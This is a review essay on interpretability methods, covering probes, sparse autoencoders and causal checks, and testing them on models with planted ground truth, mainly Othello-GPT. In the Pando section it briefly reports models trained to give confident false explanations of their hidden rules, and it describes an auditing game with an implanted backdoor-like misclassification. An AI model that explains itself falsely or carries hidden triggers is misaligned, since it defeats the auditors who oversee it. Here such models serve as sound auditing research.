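# Confirming expected structure and discovering unexpected structure in models with planted ground truth

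## Planted testbeds and what it means for structure to be unanticipated

Interpretability research examines the inside of trained neural networks to find out what they have learned and how they compute their outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights automatically, so even the people who ran it usually cannot say what a network has learned from its data. Researchers have built many tools for finding out, and they often try them on a *testbed*, a model and its training data built or chosen so that part of what the model has learned is known in advance. The known part supplies an *answer key*, the list of structures against which researchers grade a tool's output. A tool can do well on such a test by confirming structures that its user had already named. Testing whether it can also reveal structure that nobody had thought to name is a separate and harder problem.

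Suppose two analysts study a network that has learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The first wants to find out whether it keeps track of the square e3. She runs it on thousands of games, labels every position according to whether e3 is empty, black or white, and trains a small classifier to recover the label from the network's internal numbers. If the classifier also succeeds on fresh games, the network carries information about e3. The second analyst wants to find out what information the network carries in general. He has no labels to supply, because choosing one would already mean guessing at an answer, so he has to produce a list of what the network tracks himself. If the list includes something odd, such as a pattern of discs along one edge, he then has to find out whether the network uses that pattern or whether his tool produced it by accident.

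The two analysts represent two established approaches. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, distinguishes concept-based interpretability from reverse engineering. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a concept and look for the part of the network that matches it. In reverse engineering, they start with the network's parts and try to work out what each one does.

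### Probes, sparse autoencoders and causal checks

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its *activations*. A language model might produce a few thousand of them at each layer for the word "bank" in a sentence. A list of $d$ numbers is a vector $h$ in a $d$-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a fixed vector $\phi$, and the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how far $h$ lies along it. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their language models, and strengthening it made a chatbot mention the bridge in its answers.

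Many tools assume that activations are roughly sums of such directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ on the current input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a useful approximation with documented exceptions. It also describes the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. Individual neurons would then respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time.

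A *probe*, such as the e3 classifier, is a small classifier trained to predict a variable from activations, using labels that the analyst supplies. The weights of a linear probe define a direction, so the analyst learns where the information is as well as that it is present. High accuracy can mislead, because a flexible classifier can fit almost anything. Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's. A larger gap is better evidence that the activations encode the variable. Probing still requires labels, so it can only identify concepts that someone was already looking for, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

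A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder $E$ turns $h$ into a longer list $z$, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the original from it. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h).$$

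The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the absolute values in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of $z$ is a *feature*, which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), which defends SAEs as tools for discovery, cites early examples from a small language model, where one feature responds to Arabic text and another to citations in scientific papers. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) makes the same contrast for chess networks, where SAEs, unlike linear probes, do not require labelled concepts.

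Someone still has to interpret each feature, usually by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and asking a person or a language model what they have in common. This step can reintroduce expectations. Sharkey and colleagues warn that interpreters project their own concepts onto the examples, and that the method yields plausible stories even for arbitrarily chosen directions. In one study they cite, annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in the language model BERT depending on which dataset the examples came from. So although an SAE is trained without labels, the descriptions of its features may depend a good deal on what the interpreter expected to see.

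Neither tool shows that the network uses what it encodes. To test that, researchers run a *causal check*, in which they change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the analyst takes two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is", and copies an activation from the Italian prompt into the run on the French one. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation helps determine which capital the model names. The experiment reveals nothing about what the two prompts share, including the fact that the answer is a city, so whoever designs the pair decides in advance which difference to look for.

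Another causal check deletes a direction. If a probe has found direction $w$ for e3, the analyst replaces each activation $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w,$$

which leaves nothing along $w$, and then looks at whether the network's predicted moves get worse. A clear drop is evidence of use, although the deletion may have damaged neighbouring concepts too. The absence of a drop settles less, since the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

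### Why designers plant ground truth

The second analyst may report forty features with tidy descriptions, but in an ordinary model nobody can check his list, because there is no independent record of what the network contains. This problem has repeatedly misled researchers. Sharkey and colleagues collect cases in which a convincing interpretation later turned out to be false, and others in which different methods gave different accounts of the same behaviour.

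The remedy is to put something in the model on purpose. An early version was the auditing game that Chris Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI played in 2019. One researcher altered an image classifier, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher received only the altered network and had to work out the change with interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Because the first researcher knew what the change was, they could check whether the second researcher's diagnosis was right.

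Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) do this at scale in *Pando*. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, into 720 variants, each of which makes yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car. Every input lists ten named fields, and the rule is a small decision tree that uses one to four of them. The designers drew each tree at random, trained the model on 100,000 examples, and kept only models that agreed with the tree more than 95% of the time on validation data. An investigator sees ten inputs with the model's answers, sometimes with a tool's output as well, and must predict the model's decisions on other inputs. The designers can then check both the predictions and whether the investigator named the right fields.

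If a model will state its rule when asked, an investigator may succeed without the tool's help. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained some models to explain themselves truthfully, some to give a confident false explanation, and some to give none. They also compared every tool with an investigator who had only the ten examples.

Researchers can plant more than a fine-tuned rule by compiling a short program directly into a network's weights. They then know every step of its computation, but the network may have little in common with one that learned from data. More natural training makes a network more realistic but leaves more of its structure unknown in advance. For a network trained on Othello games, the rules of the game determine the correct label for every square at every move, but not what else the network has learned to use.

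A tool may report something that matches no item on the answer key. Such an *off-list finding* may be an error, or it may be a true fact about the model that the designers didn't record. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out interpretability research, lists incomplete and subjective answer keys among the problems with such evaluations. It also warns that language models may have memorised the published explanation or may guess it, in which case a system can reproduce a famous result without rediscovering it. An evaluator who counts every off-list finding as a mistake will penalise real discoveries, but accepting them all would reward fabricated ones.

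### Microscope AI

Much of the interest in discovery comes from a proposal called *microscope AI*, which Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), introduced in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Developers would train a model to predict some body of data, keep it from acting in the world, and learn from it by inspecting its internals. In the post's example, people ordinarily use Google Translate for its translations, whereas a microscope would give them access to the linguistic knowledge it has absorbed. In a comment on the post, Olah credited the term to Nick Cammarata and said that the idea owed much to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) reduced the plan to two steps. Developers first train a predictive model while checking that it performs no optimisation of its own, then use transparency tools to understand what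 it learned about the data and use that understanding to guide human decisions.

People use such a microscope hoping to learn things about the data that they could not have listed beforehand. If a tool has passed tests only on items listed in advance, we don't yet know whether it can find things that weren't listed.

### How much the analyst specified

Statisticians separate confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses fixed in advance, from exploratory research, which generates new ones. In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) suggest that studies of methods may be best placed on a continuum between the two, and note that exploration is rarely entirely free of hypotheses. The same is true of interpretability research, where three degrees of anticipation cover most of the range.

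At one end, the analyst has named the variable. The e3 probe belongs here, and so would a set of probes for ten thousand listed concepts, because every probe tests for something that somebody wrote down. Such a study finds *anticipated structure*.

In the middle case, the analyst knows what kind of thing to look for but not its identity. A typical brief is "This model has one hidden behaviour", and a search on those terms is a *blind search*. The auditing game and *Pando* are both examples. Knowing the kind can greatly narrow the search. In *Pando*, every input lists the candidate fields by name, and there are only 385 ways to choose between one and four fields out of ten. An investigator who knew those limits could in principle try every combination, but would still have to find the thresholds. The brief "something about this model is wrong" leaves far more possibilities open. Because blind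 searches differ so much in how far the brief narrows them, a success rate means little without the brief's wording.

At the far end, the analyst specifies nothing about the content and asks only what is there. A result counts as *unanticipated structure* if it is real in the model and was not among the hypotheses the analyst set out to test. Even at this end, someone must first choose the layer, the texts and the size of the dictionary. Researchers studying circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a given task, usually start by choosing the task, so they anticipate the behaviour but not the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues class this choice as a concept-based step in a procedure that otherwise looks like reverse engineering.

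### Unknown to whom

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs do poorly when a concept is an input to the task ("does this text mention dogs?") and well when it is the output ("which concepts predict clicks on a headline?"). They call a concept "unknown" when the researcher cannot specify it as the answer to the question, though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher who understands surprise might not know that surprise in a headline predicts clicks. This definition is sensible for their purpose, but it is less demanding than what the word "discovery" often suggests.

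A structure may be unknown to the analyst but known to the designer, unknown to both, or unknown to anyone. Every planted behaviour in a blind search is of the first kind, so the search can be graded. The second kind includes regularities in the training data that nobody noticed and side effects of fine-tuning. The answer key cannot contain these, so someone has to establish by other means, usually a causal check, that they are real.

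That last category is ambiguous. A description of how a network computes its answer may be new to everyone even if the mathematics or concept involved is old. Learning it adds to knowledge of the network. The goal of Microscope AI is more ambitious: to learn something about the world that the network had picked up and people did not know. Sharkey and colleagues mention an example of this, in which researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

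Some of what a network has learned may be hard to put into words. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they allow for concepts with no natural human description, which they say researchers have barely explored. Hubinger reported Olah's view that networks form clearer and more recognisable concepts as they approach human ability, then move on to concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien. This was a conjecture, drawn largely from experience with image classifiers. If it is right, an answer key written in ordinary language will miss more of what a model contains as its concepts become more alien, which is where discovery would be most valuable.

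### Variable, encoding and algorithm

Surprises also differ in whether they concern a variable, an encoding or an algorithm. A *variable* is a quantity that the network represents, such as who occupies e3. An *encoding* is how the network represents that quantity. An *algorithm* is how the network computes outputs from inputs.

Suppose the e3 analyst labels each disc black or white, and her linear probe does badly. She then relabels the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the probe does well. Given whose turn it is, the two labellings carry the same information. The network tracks e3, as she expected, but in an encoding she did not expect. Whether "mine or theirs" is a different variable from "black or white" is partly a matter of convention, but counting it as a new variable would overstate what she found, since she already had the board square in mind.

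The same confusion arises in practice when researchers compare SAE-style features before and after fine-tuning to see what changed in a model. Barez and colleagues report that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that current methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. A variable reported as new may therefore be an existing one that is now encoded differently.

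The standard example of an unexpected algorithm comes from modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face. Researchers trained a small transformer to do this, knowing the inputs, the outputs and the rule connecting them. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers using waves, and according to Sharkey and colleagues the researchers understood this only in retrospect. A probe for the correct sum could have succeeded without revealing the Fourier method.

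Designers often plant only one of the three. Zhong and colleagues know which fields decide each model's answers, but they do not claim that a fine-tuned model holds its policy as an explicit decision tree. Their answer key therefore covers the variables and thresholds but not the encoding or the algorithm. An investigator could find something about either that the designers did not know, but would get no credit for it.

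To classify a result, we need to know what the analyst had specified, who already knew about the structure, and what was new. The answers for the cases above are as follows.

| Case | Specified before looking | Who already knew | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for e3 | The variable | Analyst and designer knew the variable | That the network encodes it, and where |
| Auditing game | That someone had altered the network | The researcher who altered it | The altered behaviour, to the auditor only |
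| Hidden rule in *Pando* | The ten candidate fields | The designers | The deciding fields and thresholds, to the investigator only |
| Concepts behind headline clicks | The outcome to predict | Not the analyst; perhaps others | A link between a familiar concept and the outcome |
| Modular addition | The task | Nobody, for this network; the mathematics was old | The algorithm |

The column on what the analyst specified is the hardest to fill in from published work. Circuit studies go through many rounds of guessing and testing, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers rarely show these rounds and present only the final description. Lange and colleagues describe a related habit in other sciences, hypothesising after the results are known, in which a researcher reports an exploratory finding as though it had been the original hypothesis. Researchers can do this without meaning to mislead.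 In interpretability, the habit would make discoveries look like confirmations. An author who wants to claim a discovery may make the opposite mistake and forget how strongly the choice of data pointed towards the result. A paper that leaves the order of events unclear is weak evidence on whether a finding was anticipated. The best evidence that it was not is a dated record of what the analysts expected, made before they looked.

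## Probes for variables chosen in advance

The e3 example simplifies a real experiment motivated by a dispute about language models. Some researchers argued that a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence learns only correlations. Others suspected that it can also learn a model of the process that produced the sequence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied this question in Othello, where they could check the answer.

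In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue game transcripts with legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any of the games that begin with it. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

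### From the choice of a variable to an intervention

A probing study begins with the choice of a variable. Li and colleagues chose the state of the board, which a player needs to know which moves are legal. A short program can compute it from the list of moves, so labels are easy to produce. The board state is also hard to see from the list alone, because a single move can change the colour of discs several squares away.

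Li and colleagues then labeled each of the 64 squares in each position as black, white or empty.

They then trained the classifiers. At each layer they took the 512 activations $h$ that Othello-GPT produces after the latest move, and for each square they fitted a linear probe

$$p(\text{black, white, empty}) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh).$$

$W$ has one row of weights per label, and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities. They also fitted a nonlinear probe, $\operatorname{softmax}(W_1\operatorname{ReLU}(W_2h))$, whose hidden layer can combine activations in more complicated ways before classification. They trained the probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The best linear probe got 20.4% of the test squares wrong, and the best nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong.

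For comparison, always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of about 47%. A stricter baseline is a probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, because its activations still carry some information about the moves it receives, which a probe can use. On this network, linear probes had error rates of 27% to 29%, depending on the layer, and nonlinear probes 25% to 26%. Training on Othello had therefore improved the linear probes only a little but the nonlinear ones greatly.

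The last step is to intervene. Li and colleagues picked a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, since those layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They also tested boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach, for which the network could hardly have memorised correct answers. On those boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

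The analyst chooses the variable and its labels before training any probe, and those choices reflect what the analyst expects to find. Choosing a linear or nonlinear probe adds an expectation about how the network encodes the variable. The later steps can show that a guess was poor, but they cannot provide a better one. A classifier with three outputs will label every board square black, white or empty, however the network represents it. Even the intervention tests only a change the analyst has already described in those terms.

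Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, and this has held up well. They added that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way", which was wrong because of the labels they used for their probes.

### How a wrong label hid a linear encoding

In his March 2023 post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explained why the result had bothered him. He expected networks to represent features as directions, because they consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can easily read out any combination of directions. If Othello-GPT really encoded the board nonlinearly, that would have undermined much of his approach to interpretability. Alternatively, the model might have represented some simpler variables linearly, and the nonlinear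 probe might have been using them to compute which pieces were black and which were white.

Nanda found those variables by intervening on the model's activations rather than by running more probes. He changed the last move of one game so that a certain square went from legal to illegal, then copied the activations of individual neurons from one version into the other to see which ones mattered. A single neuron in layer 5 recovered 75% of the effect. Nanda looked at the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, in which this neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on one square and a white disc on the square diagonally next to it, while others had the colours reversed. Within a game, the neuron tended to respond on every other move.

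After swapping the colours on alternate moves, Nanda saw that the neuron responded when one square held an opponent's disc and the next held a disc belonging to the player about to move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for each, so "mine" and "theirs" are more useful to it than black and white. Nanda trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Both were highly accurate, and their directions were nearly opposite.

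Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then tested the idea systematically. They relabelled every square as mine, yours or empty and trained new linear probes on the same network. On 1,000 held-out games, the best of these was 99.6% accurate. With the original labels, the best linear probe reached about 75% and the best nonlinear probe 98.7%. (Li and colleagues' own figure for their best linear probe was a little higher, at just under 80%.)

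A few lines of algebra show why the old labels defeated a linear probe. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. Writing black as $+1$ and white as $-1$, the colour of the disc is

$$c = m \times s.$$

Suppose the network has one direction for $m$ and another for $s$. A linear probe applied to these directions can compute only a weighted sum, $am + bs + k$, which would have to be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. A disc is black when $m$ and $s$ are both $+1$ or both $-1$. The probe's outputs for those two cases add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be positive. The outputs for the two white cases, where $m$ and $s$ differ, also add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be negative. No choice of $a$, $b$ and $k$ can therefore work, however clearly the network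 represents $m$ and $s$.

The probe could still recognise empty squares. If it got all of those right and guessed the colour of every disc at random, it would be correct on about 53% of squares plus half of the remaining 47%, or roughly 76%, which is close to what the linear probes scored. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product $m \times s$, and Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had done so. If so, the nonlinearity was in the probe, which had to convert the network's variable into the one used in the labels.

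The right labels also made intervening much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer, with no step-by-step search. On 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without an intervention to 0.10, about the same as the older method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, and errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

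Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also pointed out that whether an encoding counts as linear can depend on which variable the analyst considers natural. For example, a network that computes gravity might have a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses squared distance.

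As with the e3 analyst, only the encoding was surprising, and even that had been partly predicted. Nanda later heard that Chris Olah had recorded a prediction that a linear representation underlay the nonlinear probe's results, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one. But Olah's prediction, as Nanda reports it, did not include the encoding's dependence on whose turn it was. Examining what made one neuron respond revealed that dependence, and the new probes then confirmed it.

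### Control tasks

The opposite danger is that a probe succeeds because it has learned the task on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) developed the random-label comparison that Barez and colleagues recommend to guard against this.

Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the *control task*, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Run" might always be tag 12, whether it was a noun or a verb. Since the tags have no linguistic basis, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

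A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, called selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Accuracy on the real task did not distinguish the two probes, although the second could have memorised most of its answers. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

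The control can also change a conclusion about where a network holds information. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer may have been slightly more accurate because a probe can easily identify each word from it.

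Later work questioned what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task does not resemble natural language and is close to trivial, since a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve it for every word seen in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the probe reads a random network instead of a trained one. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is only a rough measure of how much the probe has learned by itself.

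Such a check would probably not have prevented the mistake about Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had passed the comparison with a random network by a wide margin, because the trained network did contain the board. The random network had no usable representation of $m$, so the comparison could not reveal that the probe was performing the final multiplication. A control task also cannot suggest another label, so an analyst would still have to think of "mine or yours". They could then compare how well simple probes do on that label and on "black or white", and prefer "mine or yours". Barez and colleagues describe a formal version of this comparison, which favours properties that a simpler probe can extract.

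Barez and colleagues list "this property is not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy cannot support. The failed linear probe is an example. Its 75% result ruled out a linear encoding of absolute colour, but did not rule out encodings of the many other variables from which colour can be calculated.

### What a successful probe establishes

When a probe does well on fresh data, beats a random network and supports a successful intervention, it shows that the information is in the activations, that training put it there in a usable form, and that the network's output depends on it. For Othello-GPT, this settled one important part of the original dispute by showing that a network trained only to predict sequences can form an internal model of what produced them and use it. The confirmation is valuable because the prediction could have failed.

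High probe accuracy alone does not show that a model uses the decoded variable. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own versions of Othello-GPT and intervened on one layer at a time. Linear probes with relative labels were 99.5% accurate in the last three of eight layers. Yet interventions in the final two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, while those in the middle layers often worked. They suggested that the network finishes computing the board state halfway through and that later layers use that earlier version. In a single-layer network, they could decode the board state, but changing it did not affect the predicted move.

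The board may also partly be an artefact of training classifiers to find it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing networks with each other. They trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello transcripts and looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. One version was unsupervised, with no matched pairs of positions to learn from. They report up to 99% accuracy for this version, and high similarity between the models' board features. The comparison used no labels for the squares, so it supports the probing results in a different way. Yuan and Søgaard were still testing a hypothesis about the board that Li and colleagues had already stated.

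A network can represent each board well and still lack a consistent model of the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes experiments by Vafa and colleagues on versions of Othello-GPT trained on different data. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and therefore to the same legal moves. The version trained on championship games would predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it went on to produce were invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this weakness.

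An ordinary board probe would miss the inconsistency because it tests one position at a time and never checks whether two histories of the same board lead to the same predictions. Cao and colleagues infer that a model can achieve near-perfect decoding and near-perfect legal play even with a good deal of memorisation. The championship network in Li and colleagues' study fell somewhat short of perfect on both, with 5.17% illegal predictions and a best probe error of 9.4%, but an analyst could easily have taken those figures as good evidence of a world model.

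### Othello probes in 2026

In their own experiments, Cao and colleagues studied the rules that govern changes to the board rather than its state. They chose the categories in advance, separating legal moves from illegal ones and dividing the illegal ones into moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap no opposing disc, and moves that would have been legal on the other player's turn. Linear probes on the activations after layer 5 could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds of violation.

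They also built a detector that needs no labelled violations to compute its score. It measures how far the activations $h_t$ travel between one move and the next,

$$d_t = \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert_2,$$

and compares that distance with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at the same point in 2,000 legal games. With $g_t = -(d_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$, a positive value means an unusually short step. Let $A_t$ be the average of $g$ over the four steps starting at move $t$, and $B_t$ its average over the four steps before that. The score for move $t$ is

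$$S_t = \sqrt{2}\,(A_t - B_t),$$

which is high when steps become shorter, relative to normal play, from move $t$ onwards. Because it uses later moves, the detector works only after the fact.

Cao and colleagues evaluated the score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one. Guessing gives 0.50, and the detector reached about 0.68. It did best on moves that trapped nothing, at about 0.76, and worst on moves onto occupied squares, at about 0.60. Measuring the steps between SAE features instead of raw activations raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 with a gated SAE, the best of eight SAE designs.

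The result is modest, and the method is only partly unsupervised. Cao and colleagues decided in advance to detect illegal moves, calibrated the score on games known to be legal, and needed labelled illegal moves to learn which of the eight SAEs worked best. Still, the detector depends less on a predefined list of variables than a probe does, and in principle it could respond to a disturbance that nobody had named. It would then indicate only that something unusual had happened at a certain move, since the score cannot distinguish even the three known kinds of violation. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the step length plays any causal role.

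Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, invented variants of Othello and trained single networks on mixtures of two games. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear, and the starting position and the rule for legal moves also differ. A third, called Iago, keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the words that stand for the squares. Chawla and colleagues took the labels mine, yours and empty from the earlier work, but left open whether a network trained on two games would have one representation of the board or two.

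The model mostly used one representation of the board for all the games. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could change that representation in the first two variants nearly as effectively as probes trained on those variants. Iago at first looked like an exception, because its probe directions had a similarity of only 0.03 to the ordinary ones, no better than chance. But when Chawla and colleagues searched for a rotation that would line up the two sets, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way.

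They then tested this causally by giving the network a game in ordinary notation, rotating its activations partway through, and checking whether it predicted the correct moves in Iago's notation. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing, the network scored close to 1 when they applied the rotation at any layer but the last, and $-2.9$ without it. As with the colours, the shared structure had looked absent in a direct comparison because the analysts were not yet comparing it in the right form.

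Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied how the separate probe directions relate. An ordinary set of probes has 192 directions, three for each square, with nothing linking "e3 is mine" to "e4 is mine". Lee and colleagues trained a probe that builds each direction by combining a vector for the square and a vector for the colour through a shared *binding matrix*. They could recover the original linear probes from this smaller set of parts. They suggest that directions found by probing may be projections of a more structured underlying representation.

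They specified the squares, the colours and the way of combining them, but the labels did not include the layout of the board. The probe's weights still had geometric patterns that matched the layout. This is some evidence of structure beyond the labels, though the structure is hardly unexpected. Li and colleagues had already plotted their probe weights and found that neighbouring squares formed a rough grid. They also found a jumbled version of the grid in a random network, so geometric patterns, like accuracy figures, need to be compared with a baseline.

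In all of these studies, the analysts supplied the board or the rules of the game in advance. They differed in how much else they left for the network to determine.

| Study | What the analysts specified | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Black, white or empty for each square | Whether the network encodes and uses it |
| Nanda and colleagues | Mine, yours or empty, after Nanda had examined a neuron | Whether linear probes and vector addition would work |
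| Yuan and Søgaard | The hypothesis that models learn the board's layout | How closely different models agree |
| Cao and colleagues, probes | Legal moves and three kinds of violation | Whether linear probes can separate them |
| Cao and colleagues, detector | Illegality as the target, and legal games for calibration | Which moves would produce unusual steps |
| Chawla and colleagues | The rules of each game and the relative labels | Whether two games share one board representation |
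| Lee and colleagues | Squares, colours and a form of composition | The geometry of the resulting vectors |

Once probes have confirmed a variable, researchers can use it to evaluate other tools. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to describe neurons, and uses probes for the board, discs that have just changed colour, and the square just played to check whether the trees capture the relevant features. The evaluation therefore relies partly on the variables that earlier analysts thought to look for.

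## Label-free methods graded against a prepared list

The main limitation of probes is that they need labels. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't, but researchers still usually judge whether an SAE has worked by comparing its features with a list of variables that someone expected the network to hold. This makes the test confirmatory even though the method is unsupervised, because the SAE may have learned thousands of other features that don't affect the score.

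### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) built the most detailed test of this kind in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. Researchers had been judging SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations and how few features they used, or by reading examples of what each feature responded to. Neither approach shows whether an SAE has found the features it should. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with board games, where the expected features can be listed in advance. They used Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT and a chess network of the same design, which was trained on 16 million human games written as lists of moves and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

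The answer key consists of *board state properties*, yes-or-no facts about the board such as "there is a knight on f3". Twelve kinds of chess piece on 64 squares give 768 properties, and two kinds of Othello disc give 128. Karvonen and colleagues also made a second chess list of strategic properties, such as checks, pins and forks, which they chose from their own knowledge of the game and from earlier work on AlphaZero.

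They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth layer, where linear probes had already done well. Each SAE had 4,096 or 8,192 features to describe 512 activations. Some used a new training method called *p-annealing*, which replaces the usual penalty on the sum of the feature values with a penalty on $\sum_i f_i^p$. Lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training brings the penalty closer to a count of the active features.

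To score an SAE, they first turned each feature into a classifier. Let $f_i(x)$ be the strength of feature $i$ on activations $x$, and $f_i^{\max}$ its largest value in the data. For a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > t\, f_i^{\max},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The classifier's *precision* $P$ is the share of positions where it is on that really have the property. Its *recall* $R$ is the share of positions with the property where it is on. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is high only if both are high. *Coverage* takes the best F1 score that any feature achieves for each property $g$ on the list $\mathcal G$, and averages these scores:

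$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g).$$

An SAE scores 1 if every listed property has a feature that detects it perfectly.

*Board reconstruction* allows several features to share the work. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find, for each property, all the features that detected it with at least 95% precision. In another 1,000 games they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its features was on. They then compared the whole predicted board $\hat b_t(x)$ with the real one $b(x)$, and averaged over the test positions $\mathcal D$:

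$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\ \max_t\ F_1\big(\hat b_t(x);\, b(x)\big).$$

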